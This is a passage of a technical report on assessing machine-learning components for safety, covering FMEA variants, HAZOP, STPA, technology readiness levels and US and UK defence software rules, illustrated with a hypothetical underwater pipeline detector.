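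Campean and colleagues tried the list on a cruise control system that reads speed limit signs. Drivers of cars with this feature have complained that the car braked harshly after reading a limit that was too low, and that it missed signs. The researchers analysed the speed limit and the distance to the sign separately, because a car can read a sign correctly and still overestimate how far away it is.

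For the pipeline detector, the list would include failures that the three-row table leaves out. If the vehicle moves at 1.5 metres per second and the detector's output arrives half a second late, the marked position will be off by 0.75 metres, even if the detector placed the pipe perfectly in the image. Intermittent detection could make the autopilot switch repeatedly between tracking and searching. Engineers can list these failures without knowing how the network works internally. The list stays short because the detector has a single fixed task, unlike an AI agent that chooses its own actions.

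The cause column is still a problem. Under the handbook's rule, if a function receives a wrong input, the failure belongs to the function that supplied it. A blurred image from a dirty lens therefore goes in the camera's worksheet. But a sharp image of an unusual seabed is a correct input, so an error on that image stays in the detector's worksheet with no cause listed. Campean and colleagues propose finding causes by breaking the function into smaller functions and looking at how those fail. This works until the engineers reach the network itself. Campean and colleagues describe their case study as a preliminary validation, and it ends before the analysis reaches effects and ratings.

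### Rating an error by what the vehicle does next

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed an FMEA for classifiers in 2019. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), it can identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of self-driving cars. A classifier fails when it mistakes one class for another, so its possible failures are easy to list, and with k classes there are k(k − 1) of them.

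The method rates an error by its "incurred severity", which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains as a difference between two worst cases. Let a(c) be the action that the vehicle takes when it perceives class c, and let S(a, t) be the worst harm that action a can cause when the true class is t. The incurred severity of perceiving c when the truth is t is then

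S(a(c), t) − S(a(t), t).

If a car drives less cautiously near cyclists than near pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist probably has a positive incurred severity. A correct classification has an incurred severity of zero.

Suppose the pipeline detector also labels each stretch of pipe as exposed or buried. The vehicle stays three metres above exposed pipe but drops to one metre above buried pipe to get a clearer sonar image. On a scale from 0 to 10, the worst harm from passing over exposed pipe might be 6 at one metre and 1 at three metres. Mistaking exposed pipe for buried pipe then has an incurred severity of 6 − 1 = 5. An accuracy score would count this mistake the same as the opposite one, which gives a poorer image but makes a collision no more likely.

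This improves the severity column, because the rating now follows from the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers could also use the result in training. The National Academies committee suggests cost-sensitive learning, in which errors in dangerous situations count for more in the loss. But if the severities come from an ordinal scale, subtracting them has the same weakness as multiplying them.

The method is also limited in practice because engineers need to know the rules the planner uses to choose the vehicle's action from what it perceives. According to the review, these rules may not be available, but a later proposal by Salay and others requires only that the planner obey a formal set of safety rules. The 2019 method also did not yet cover objects that the system misses, invents or misplaces, which are the three failures in the detector's table. To turn severity into risk, engineers would also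 need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in real use, so the occurrence column has no better basis than before.

### Harm from outputs that have not failed

An FMEA can also miss dangers because it covers only failures. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe how a learned component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping system correctly locates old lane markings that roadworkers have replaced, and the car drifts out of its lane. A pipeline detector could cause a similar problem by accurately marking an abandoned pipe beside the one the vehicle should inspect.

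They distinguish four modes by whether an output is accurate and whether it is "expected", meaning consistent with what engineers saw when they validated the model. They also compare the size of an error with separate limits for accuracy, the requirement and safety. Suppose the requirement allows the detector to be wrong by 0.5 metres, but a strong current means that an error above 0.4 metres could cause a collision. An error of 0.45 metres meets the requirement but is unsafe, and an FMEA might leave it out because the detector has not failed.

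The two unexpected modes most resemble the problem in the third row of the table, where nobody can name a cause. For example, a network with good average results may fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. Smith and colleagues suggest distribution shift and insufficient validation as the two main reasons for unexpected outputs. These explanations are probably right, but they apply to almost any surprising error, so they do not help engineers predict a particular one.

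Smith and colleagues think engineers can prevent much of the expected harm with better training data and a loss that penalises hazardous outputs. For unexpected harm, they rely more on safeguards in the running system, such as monitors and a second, different implementation of the same function. Their template for arguing that accurate outputs are safe allows engineers to show that the system blocks an output once it crosses the safety limit, which assumes that the system can detect the crossing. Engineers would need to justify the same assumption to assign a low detection rating, and the pipeline vehicle cannot detect the crossing without a source of information other than the detector.

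Smith and colleagues present their list of failure modes as a supplement to FMEA and a guide to thinking, and they do not claim that it is complete. They also leave out interactions between components.

### What a list of output failures leaves out

Lists of this kind capture missed, false, misplaced and late detections, and a team can write one in an afternoon. But *missed* covers different events. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that AI errors vary in size and in their pattern over time, which failure modes for a single output do not show. Suppose the detector processes two images per second while the vehicle moves at one metre per second, and it misses the pipe in 30 images out of 1,000. If the misses are scattered, the vehicle can fill each gap from the images before and after it. If they come in a row, the vehicle travels 15 metres without a detection. The worksheet entry and the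 miss rate are the same in both cases.

A team can and should add rows for long gaps and large errors, but it still cannot predict which seabed will produce them. A list of outputs is therefore more useful for planning how the vehicle should respond to a failure than for estimating how often it will happen.

### Analysing the training process

A different approach applies FMEA to the work that produces the network. Car makers have long used process FMEA for manufacturing, where each row lists a production step, such as tightening a bolt, and the ways it can go wrong. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, suggests process-level FMEA for machine learning but gives little guidance.

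*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) sets out to fill this gap. It divides machine learning into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting (loading into storage), validating and preprocessing the data; training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model; and analysing feedback from use. Each step has a description, several possible failures and a recommended mitigation for most of them. The result is a partly completed worksheet, to which a team adds its own ratings and RPNs.

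Several entries would help a team building the pipeline detector. Slow data collection can leave a model with outdated images, for example from another season, so the team should specify when and where to collect new ones. A test set that resembles the training data too closely can give false confidence, so the team should collect an independent one. A detector that keeps learning at sea could pick up errors that no test has covered, and Schmitt and colleagues recommend switching off such learning.

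They say that machine learning specialists already know most of these mitigations but tend to use them to fix poor performance after it appears. The worksheet puts the checks in order beforehand and gives safety assessors a format they recognise. Engineers can also use it after an accident, such as the vehicle hitting a pipe, to go back through the eleven steps and find one they handled badly.

Some failure modes are paired with weak mitigations. For an unsuitable algorithm, the recommended mitigation is to optimise its settings, which may improve the algorithm without making it suitable. For poorly designed input features, it is to keep detailed records of how the team transformed the data, which helps someone find the mistake later but does not correct it. A team that treated the worksheet as a checklist could complete these rows without reducing the risk.

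The ratings are also harder to justify than in a factory. A factory may tighten a million bolts a year, so engineers can count how often the step goes wrong, but a team that trains one detector each season has no comparable count. Its training data will always be incomplete, so "incomplete data" arguably has an occurrence rating of 10 in every project. A useful rating would have to reflect how much the missing data matter, which depends on the inputs the team failed to think of.

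In a 2019 mailing-list post titled *Failure Modes in ML*, Pai, one of the researchers behind the hazard contribution modes, observed that a published list of machine learning failures mixed failures of the component with failures of the process that built it. He wrote that the process failures would be potential causes of the component failures. For example, collecting too few images of buried pipe is a process failure that may cause the detector to miss pipes. The ML FMEA describes this link in words but does not show how strong it is, so engineers cannot calculate how much another thousand images would reduce the miss rate.

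This approach deals with unforeseen errors only indirectly, by using more varied data and an independent test, which should make them less common. But the completed worksheet is evidence only of careful work, and a carefully trained detector can still misplace the pipe on an unusual seabed.

Schmitt and colleagues do not measure any benefit from the worksheet, either by comparing teams that used it with teams that did not or by reporting errors it helped prevent. They say a proof of concept is still needed. Five of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth works at TÜV Rheinland, a certification company. Both companies have an interest in a document that can support a safety case, though their experience also helps them know what assessors ask for.

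### Starting from the vehicle

Engineers can also begin with the harm and work back to the detector, which helps with a weakness in traditional methods. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that analysis under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, was designed to find hardware and software faults, not the performance limits of AI components. A detector can misplace a pipe even when every part of the vehicle works as designed.

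One method of this kind is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for pipework. For each flow in a plant, a team combines properties such as pressure with guidewords such as "more" and "less" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. The technique also works for data flowing between parts of a computer system. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts it to perception systems and illustrates it with a partial analysis of automated lane keeping.

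Molloy and McDermid's analysis centres on the "world model", the vehicle's internal description of its surroundings. The part of the vehicle that makes decisions has to treat this model as true because it has nothing to check it against. A correct decision rule can therefore produce dangerous behaviour if the model is wrong. They call a significant difference between the model and reality a hazardous internal system state. They specify "significant" because every model is slightly late and approximate.

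For the pipeline vehicle, a team could apply guidewords to the pipe position that the detector sends to the autopilot. For "more", the team might consider a distance that is too long, which would make the vehicle turn too late. For "other than", it might consider the position of a different pipe. The team would then write requirements in response, for example that the autopilot must reject a position that jumps by more than a metre between images.

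HAZOP can also help a team look for causes in the environment. The review of perception testing describes using it on the camera and lidar (laser ranging sensor) of an emergency braking system to find triggering conditions, the SOTIF standard's current term for circumstances that could set off dangerous behaviour. But the review also warns that a network may have learned weaknesses that lead to worse behaviour than any outside influence engineers would normally suspect. Prompted by the word "less", a team would probably think of murky water, but it would be less likely to think of an odd pattern of ripples that the network happened to learn.

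System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) depends less on guessing such causes. Engineers first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the vehicle as a set of control loops and ask, for each command, when it would be unsafe to give it, not give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe case and write constraints to prevent it.

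In the pipeline vehicle, the command "move towards the marked position" is unsafe if the mark is wrong and the vehicle is too close to stop in time. One resulting constraint would be the echo sounder's two-metre stop, which applies regardless of the detector's output. STPA can therefore deal with errors that nobody has foreseen, an advantage over a worksheet that needs a cause for each row.

The engineers still need to know how often the detector fails. Suppose the echo sounder fails to stop the vehicle in 1 percent of the cases where it should. If the detector sends the vehicle towards the pipe once in ten missions, there will be about one collision per 1,000 missions. If it does so five times per mission, there will be about one every 20 missions. Engineers using STPA would identify the same unsafe command in both cases and might set the same constraint, although perhaps only the first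 vehicle would be acceptable.

The echo sounder does not protect the inspection itself. To confirm that the vehicle has photographed the right pipe, the engineers might compare its track with a map of the pipeline, provided that the map and the vehicle's position estimates are accurate.

The car industry has long experience of hazard analysis, but Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that researchers have not systematically studied the hazards that arise from the limitations of neural networks in self-driving cars. They propose a workflow that combines the usual hazard analysis with security threat analysis, because an attacker may exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidental errors.

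### Using the methods together

The German car industry association has published a guide to choosing among risk analysis methods for software-based systems (VDA, 2025). It covers FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, with advice on when to use each during development. The methods serve different purposes, so a team working on the pipeline vehicle could reasonably use STPA for the vehicle, a list of output failures for the detector and the ML FMEA for the detector's training.

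The team should also keep the row whose cause is unknown. If it has no evidence about occurrence, it can assume the worst and enter an occurrence rating of 10, which raises the RPN for a misplaced pipe from 128 to 8 × 10 × 8 = 640. If tests of the echo sounder then justify lowering the detection rating from 8 to 2, the RPN falls to 160. These RPNs are as crude as any others, but with this approach engineers can focus on a safeguard they can test rather than an occurrence rating they would have to invent.

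No published study seems to apply these methods to the same learned component and count what each one finds. Counts alone would not show which method is best, because a team can produce more rows by splitting one failure into several. A better trial would give the same frozen detector to separate teams, each using a different method, and then run the vehicle at sea under supervision. Researchers could check how many of the failures that occurred each team had listed beforehand, and how many no team had listed.

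## What does a technology readiness level say about a trained model?

Engineers often rate how mature a technology is with a technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA formally defined those levels in 1989 and adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. According to *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)*, a NASA document, spacecraft had become more complex, and NASA needed to judge how immature technology could affect a programme's cost, schedule and technical success. In the NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels*, Mankins (1995) wrote that the levels also allow consistent comparisons between different types of technology, such as a fuel tank and a navigation program.

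### Readiness assessments in US defence

The scale spread to weapons programmes after a 1999 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress. The auditors concluded that programmes took on more risk when they used immature technology, and recommended wider use of TRLs. The Defense Department endorsed the scale in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

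In an assessment, independent specialists identify the "critical technology elements", which are elements that the system depends on and that are new or have a new application. They examine the test evidence and give each element a TRL. Before a major programme can enter full development, a senior official must normally certify that the programme has demonstrated its technology in a "relevant environment", the setting for TRLs 5 and 6. By the production decision, critical elements should be able to reach TRL 7. If an element is too immature, the programme can develop it further, use an alternative or relax its requirements.

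The pipeline detector would be a critical element because it is new and the vehicle uses it to steer. The table shortens the Department's definitions and adds examples of evidence that might support each level for the detector.

| TRL | What engineers have done | Example for the pipeline detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed basic principles | Research shows that networks can recognise shapes in sonar images |
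| 2 | Formulated an application | A paper proposes using a network to find pipelines |
| 3 | Proved the concept | A network finds pipes in a small set of images |
| 4 | Tested components together in a laboratory | The detector processes representative recordings |
| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment | The detector processes difficult, realistic images on the vehicle's type of computer |
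| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype vehicle follows a pipe in a realistic test tank |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | The prototype follows a real pipeline at sea |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the final system | The finished vehicle meets its requirements in the expected conditions |
| 9 | Used the final system successfully in missions | The vehicle completes commercial inspections |

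### One item in one environment

When assessors assign a TRL, they assert that someone has demonstrated a particular item in a particular environment. The Department's example is a head-mounted computer display. Vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had tried early prototypes, which supported TRL 6. For the display to reach TRL 7, the military would have to test it in the infantry soldier's own environment, which may include combat, harsh weather and long marches.

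A relevant environment is meant to simulate the most important and most demanding aspects of operation, and the Department of Defense warns that a few demonstrations in favourable conditions are not enough. Engineers can either test the element across the full range of intended uses, or test the important uses and extend the results to the rest with accepted analytical techniques.

Engineers can't calculate the detector's errors in murky water from its errors in clear water, so they have to test it across the full range of conditions or claim readiness for only a narrower range.

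Suppose a vehicle has spent two years inspecting exposed pipe in clear water, and its frozen detector has reached TRL 9 for that work. The operator wants to use the vehicle in the North Sea, where the water is murkier and sand covers much of the pipe. If nobody has tested the detector on images from such conditions, its level there is arguably 3. Under the Department's software definitions, partially representative data is enough at TRL 3, while the typical evidence for TRL 4 includes a prototype that processes fully representative data. The detector's connections to the camera and autopilot are as mature as before, but the evidence that it can find the pipe doesn't cover the new conditions.

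*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission, dealt with this problem by plotting readiness against generality, the range of tasks and situations a technology can handle. It gave remotely controlled ground inspection robots TRL 9. Autonomous inspection robots got TRL 7 because the main suppliers did not yet offer them, despite many successful trials. The ratings came from published reports and products, not from new tests of the robots.

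A supplier can therefore raise the detector's level by narrowing the claim. This is legitimate if the limits stay attached to the score, as in "TRL 9 for exposed pipe in at least five metres of visibility", but misleading if a brochure shortens it to "TRL 9 pipeline detection". *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a proposal for scoring AI projects, sensibly says that assessors should judge a technology at the scope its developers claim. If the developers claim all pipelines but have evidence only for exposed ones, they get the level that this evidence supports for all pipelines.

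When a network is retrained, engineers have to decide whether to score its design or its weights, as they do with DNV GL's novelty classes. If they add North Sea images and retrain the detector, the design has completed two years of successful missions, but not with the new weights. The Department expects teams to fix defects in software at TRL 9, so a change does not necessarily cancel the level. But retraining usually changes much more than a small code fix does. It would be safer to score the new weights on their own tests. If they did well on stored images and in a test tank, they might be at TRL 6, even for the clear water where the old version had TRL 9.

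### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapted the scale to the way teams develop learned components. An earlier version appeared in Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. The 2022 framework has ten levels:

| Level | Stage | Main work |
|---|---|---|
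| 0 | First principles | Develop an idea and its mathematics |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Test in simulation or on benchmark data and write research requirements |
| 3 | System development | Turn research code into a well-designed prototype |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Demonstrate the technology on real data from the intended use |
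| 5 | Capability | Hand the technology over from researchers to a product team |
| 6 | Application development | Bring the code up to product quality and test robustness |
| 7 | Integration | Test the model inside the larger system |
| 8 | Mission-ready | Test the final form under expected conditions |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitor, maintain and update the system |

Lavin's level numbers do not match NASA's. Vasquez and colleagues equate Lavin's level 2 with NASA's TRL 3 and place level 4 at TRL 5, so a supplier that reports "level 4" needs to say which scale it means.

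The framework covers data in much more detail than NASA's scale does. A team could use simulated images of pipes at level 2, but would need real ones at level 4. At level 6 it would test how well the detector generalises to images from other sources, and how changes in the data between development and use affect it. At level 7 it would choose a fixed "golden dataset" for comparing successive versions. It would also run metamorphic tests, like Yousaf and colleagues' search with slightly altered underwater images. At level 8 the detector could run in shadow mode, processing live images while something else steers the vehicle.

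Each level ends with a review, where the reviewers either "graduate" the technology or list the remaining work. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. The wider panel brings in people who know things the developers may not, such as a vehicle pilot who has seen how quickly currents bury a pipe.

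The team records its progress on a TRL Card, which lists the project's owner and reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. The card also records what developers often keep to themselves, including modelling assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases. The detector's card might include the note "trained on one pipeline; no images with visibility below three metres". An operator reading this would know not to rely on the detector's readiness level in the North Sea.

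Teams can also move a component back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A discovery switchback follows a technical surprise. In their example, an algorithm works only with a class of camera that the product might not have, so the team has to prove the concept again on a cheaper one. In a review switchback, a panel sends the component back, often because priorities or funding have changed. Embedded switchbacks are built into the process. After a switchback, the component has to pass the intervening reviews again, which is more demanding than training the model on more data.

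It is unclear how far back a deployed component must go when it changes. Lavin and colleagues say in their description of level 9 that any change must send it back to level 7 or earlier, but in their account of embedded switchbacks they give level 4. The difference would matter to the pipeline operator because at level 7 the team would retest the retrained detector inside the vehicle, while at level 4 it would also have to show again that the detector works on real data from the intended use. Level 4 seems the better choice for a move to the North Sea.

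### The meteor cameras

One of the paper's five use cases is a network that detects meteors, and its problems are similar to the pipeline detector's. NASA's Cameras for Allsky Meteor Surveillance project records the night sky with hundreds of ordinary security cameras. Scientists originally collected the hard disks and sorted meteors from planes, birds and clouds by hand. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, a NASA research programme, set out to automate this work.

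At level 1, the team studied how meteors differ visually from other lights, including aircraft tail lights and the eyes of cats peering into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3, it built a rough version of the whole process, from recordings to results, then improved the parts. The level 4 reviewers, who included scientists, engineers and product managers, helped the team find and correct an imbalance in the data. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have overlooked the solutions without these reviewers.

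For level 5 the team built a website where users could see the previous night's meteors and check the network's predictions. User feedback led to a new way of varying the training images at level 6. Level 7 was difficult because the team had to connect its work to an older system built by other organisations. At level 8 the team tried active learning to make use of the project's large store of unlabelled recordings. Test scores rose slightly, but the team sent active learning back to level 7 for the next release so that it would not delay the rest.

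At level 9, the network still needed monitoring because smoke and changing cloud patterns affect the view of the sky. It also made a new kind of error at stations in Australia and New Zealand, where it mistook fireflies and other insects for meteors. The pipeline detector might likewise make new kinds of errors in the North Sea. The meteor project could handle this by sending uncertain detections to scientists. A vehicle without a pilot has to turn without human review, so a false detection could send it after the wrong object.

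### Evidence for the framework

The meteor project's camera network grew sixfold, and the project discovered ten new meteor showers. But automation and more cameras could explain much of these results, and there was no comparison with a similar team that did not use readiness levels. The claim that reviewers caught problems the team would have missed is a judgement by people close to the work. Three of the paper's authors were affiliated with the Frontier Development Lab.

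The other use cases have the same limitation. Lavin and colleagues say the framework has been validated in many settings, but they generated and analysed no datasets for the paper. Their experience with varied work, from particle physics to a recycling app, makes the advice plausible. They also warn that the framework is like a pilot's checklist, not an autopilot.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises the levels alongside several other scales, and Vasquez and colleagues built them into their own scale. This shows that other specialists find the ideas useful, but not that teams using them produce fewer failures. Researchers could test that by recording the level of many learned components at launch and then comparing their failure rates in service.

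### Maturity and safety

The Defense Department largely agrees with a common objection to TRLs, that a mature technology can still be unsafe. Its guidebook says that TRLs are "not a measure of design validity" and that assessments may not address reliability or system safety. A detector could reach TRL 9 after a hundred commercial inspections even if it hit the pipe on three of them, as long as the customers considered those missions successful overall.

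Defenders of the scale can reply that it was designed for investment and scheduling decisions, and that defence programmes have separate safety rules. This is a good answer as long as buyers understand it. The description of a conference talk, ITEC's *Mind the Gap* (2026), reports that decision makers and developers struggle to interpret TRLs as indicators of trust, which suggests that many buyers do not understand it.

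Recent US guidance uses TRL alongside other measures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced a scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. Yalim and Handley (2025) applied that scale to AI in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, treats TRL as one of five areas of readiness in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). The others include whether a technology meets an approved, funded requirement and whether soldiers are willing and able to adopt it. The packet links to a February 2025 edition of the Department's guidebook and lists a software readiness level as "coming soon". Outside defence, the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, recommended that a US government working group consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels".

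Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose five gates that military AI should pass before deployment: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. For the justified confidence gate, a programme would test the system in varied and extreme conditions, then decide whether its error rate is acceptable for the mission. A 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon.

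These gates would stop a programme from treating a successful demonstration as proof of safety. They help less with deciding how much evidence is enough, which Browne and Bailey leave largely to the programme. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) used an earlier version and found that hypothetical systems with high TRLs often fell short on the added criteria. This illustrates the framework but doesn't show how common the problem is in real systems.

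### Rare inputs

Browne and Bailey also point out that a model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, suppose the detector always misplaces the pipe on one unusual kind of seabed, which occurs at random about once per 1,000 km of pipeline. A 50 km sea trial has about a 95 percent chance of not encountering that seabed, because e^(−50/1000) ≈ 0.95, so the detector would probably reach TRL 7 with the fault undetected. A fleet that inspected 10,000 km a year would then encounter that seabed about ten times annually.

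Assessors who follow the Department's guidebook should demand tests in the most stressing conditions, which partly addresses this problem. They could require tests in murky water and strong currents, but not on a kind of seabed that nobody knew was a problem. Lavin and colleagues similarly consider problems with real-world data "impossible to anticipate and design for". They recommend shadow testing before launch and monitoring afterwards, but these can reveal an unforeseen problem only once the vehicle meets it.

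Under the framework, teams also calculate a risk for each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure by the requirement's value, an integer from 1 to 10. If accurate positioning has a value of 8 and the detector fails in 1 percent of cases, the risk is 0.08. The team has no failure probability for the unusual seabed, so it can't calculate that risk or fill in the occurrence column of an FMEA worksheet.

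Vasquez and colleagues first assign a level from 1 to 9 based on where the developers tested the technology. To keep a good demonstration from hiding deeper problems, they then cap the level if there is evidence of a deficiency in any of six areas: the specification, access to data, data quality, legal rights to the data, expert knowledge or the algorithm. The final level is the lowest of the initial level and any caps. For example, a detector with a successful sea trial might earn level 7, but if its labels were inconsistent enough to justify a cap of 4, its final level would be 4.

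This would expose some detectors that had done well in an easy trial. However, only a known deficiency triggers a cap, so missing information has no effect. Developers who report that they have few images of buried pipe may see their level fall, while those who have never considered burial stay at 7. A buyer could correct this by requiring evidence in each area before granting a high level, although developers would then have to document far more.

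### Levels that can fall

The original scale also suggests steady progress from 1 to 9. The evidence for a detector can go out of date when the seabed changes or engineers retrain the detector, whereas a valve is no less mature when the company orders another one. Lavin and colleagues call the assumption of steady progress a fault of the traditional framework and propose switchbacks to fix it. Even on the traditional scale, though, general use may reveal flaws that force developers to withdraw a system and reconsider its level, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note.

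Monitoring can show when to do this. Vasquez and colleagues reserve their top level for systems with checks for drift and a defined process for retraining or feedback, so a deployed system without monitoring can reach only level 8. For the pipeline vehicle, engineers could compare the brightness and contrast of new images with those of the training images. These statistics would be easy to collect but might not change when the detector starts to fail on a new pattern of sand. Engineers could also have people label a sample of images from each mission, which would measure errors directly, but only after the mission.

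Switchbacks may also discourage retraining. If every retraining sends the detector back to level 7, an operator under contract to supply a level 9 system has a reason to postpone retraining, even when the current version is making errors. A contract could avoid this by setting a maximum error rate and a deadline for retesting instead of requiring a permanent level.

### Scoring by language model

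Assessment takes time and depends on the assessors' judgement. The Defense Department warns that contractors can be too optimistic about maturity when competing for funding. Some researchers have therefore tried to automate the scoring. Vasquez and colleagues describe an earlier assistant that estimated TRLs through conversation, using language models trained on about 2,500 examples. On eight real prototypes, it matched the experts' level in four cases and was one level off in three.

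An error of one level can matter a lot, since the difference between TRL 6 and TRL 7 is whether the vehicle has been to sea. Vasquez and colleagues use a panel of language models to assign the level. One model judges the test environment, and six others each look for deficiencies in one area. A fixed rule takes the lowest result, and a final model may lower that score but cannot raise it above the panel's caps. They tried the panel on graduate theses and found that it avoided the inflated scores that single models gave.

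The panel reads only a written description of the project. It could notice a supplier claiming that a detector works on all pipelines after testing it on one, a common overclaim that is useful to catch. But the panel would miss the detector's reliance on the ridge of sand beside the pipe, because the supplier would not have known to write that down.

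## How do defence, aviation and space programmes accept learned components?

A readiness level shows how far testing has gone, but someone still has to decide whether to put the component into service. In defence, aviation and space, those people work largely from software rules that predate the wide use of neural networks. The rules were mostly written for programs that engineers can compare with a written specification. The pipeline detector's specification is largely its training images, so each field has had to decide what other evidence to accept.

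### Grading software in US defence

US military programmes manage hazards under *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's system safety standard. The Department issued revision E in 2012 and a change notice in 2023. Engineers rate a hardware hazard by its severity and probability. They do not estimate a probability for software, because its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", according to a passage of the standard reproduced by LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools.

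Engineers instead ask how much control the software has over the hazardous equipment. They combine one of five control categories with one of four severities to get a criticality index, where 1 is the most critical:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
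| Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum "level of rigor". At index 4, engineers only have to run safety-specific tests. At index 3, they test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on how to do this work.

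Suppose a navy uses the pipeline vehicle to inspect a fuel line at one of its bases, and a collision could cause a leak that costs $3 million, which makes the hazard critical. If the vehicle steers by the detector alone, the detector is autonomous and gets an index of 1. If the vehicle also has an echo sounder that can stop it in time, the detector is semi-autonomous and gets an index of 2. If a pilot steers by the camera picture and the detector only draws a box on the screen, the detector is influential and gets an index of 4.

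The grading does not require anyone to estimate how often the detector misplaces the pipe, so it avoids the invented occurrence rating in the FMEA worksheet. The difficulty comes in the work that follows. Engineers can analyse the detector's requirements, such as the accuracy the autopilot needs, and its architecture, such as what the vehicle does when detections stop. They can also review the code that runs the network, but that code would be almost the same for a network that recognises cats. The weights make this network a pipeline detector, and engineers cannot review them in the same way.

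A programme that leaves some of the work unfinished must record a risk, which is high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The navy could therefore use the detector with the echo sounder, even without a convincing design analysis, if a sufficiently senior official accepted a serious risk. The missing evidence would at least be on record, but the risk level depends only on the index and the unfinished work, so a good detector and a poor one would get the same level.

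### US guidance on testing AI

The Department addresses the detector's quality mainly through testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the rules for programmes that buy software, using a hypothetical AI system for military targeting. Such a programme must write a test strategy, but the core testing guidance does not cover everything it needs for AI. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides the rest in supplementary guidance, where it covers AI-specific metrics and asks programmes to characterise the conditions in which the system will operate.

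The study rated the rules' coverage of AI testing as "explicit", meaning that the rules address it directly, when the supplementary guidance was included. This rating describes the content of the documents, not how well programmes test, and it depends on programmes using both the core and supplementary guidance. A navy team that read only the core guidance could write a test strategy for the detector that looked acceptable but gave one overall miss rate, without separate rates for buried and exposed pipe.

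### The UK's directive on AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) applies to every defence project that includes AI. Its first part (version 1.1, November 2024) separates compulsory requirements ("must") from recommended practice ("should"), and a second part will contain guidance.

According to the directive, software engineers normally start with what the system must do, derive high-level requirements for what the software must do, and then write low-level requirements for how it will do it. They can trace each step in both directions, down to the code and its tests. The Ministry of Defence explains that with machine learning, engineers often lose this trace at the low-level requirements. For the pipeline detector, a high-level requirement might be "mark the pipe to within half a metre when visibility is at least three metres",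 but nobody can write the low-level requirements for how to recognise a pipe.

Instead, the project must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. A navy, for example, would have to state how many images it needs at each burial depth and from how many pipelines. A reviewer who knows the seabed could dispute these numbers, which nobody could do with the network's weights.

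The project must keep separate training, test and verification data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. Where possible, engineers should also collect the verification data separately, and include cases on and beyond the edge of the operating envelope. The Ministry also recommends balanced data, in which rare cases may appear more often than in reality. This measures the rare cases better but can distort the overall error rate. For example, a detector that misses 1 percent of exposed pipe and 20 percent of buried pipe would miss 10.5 percent on verification data split evenly between the two, but only 2.9 percent on a route that is 10 percent buried. Engineers therefore have to reweight the result before comparing it with a requirement for the route.

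Several other compulsory requirements address problems that a valve does not have. The project must show that the AI behaves safely on inputs from outside its envelope. After an update, the project must test old behaviour as well as new. If engineers tested the detector on a different computer from the one in the vehicle, they must analyse the differences between the two computers. Once the vehicle is in service, the operator must monitor the detector's performance and the environment.

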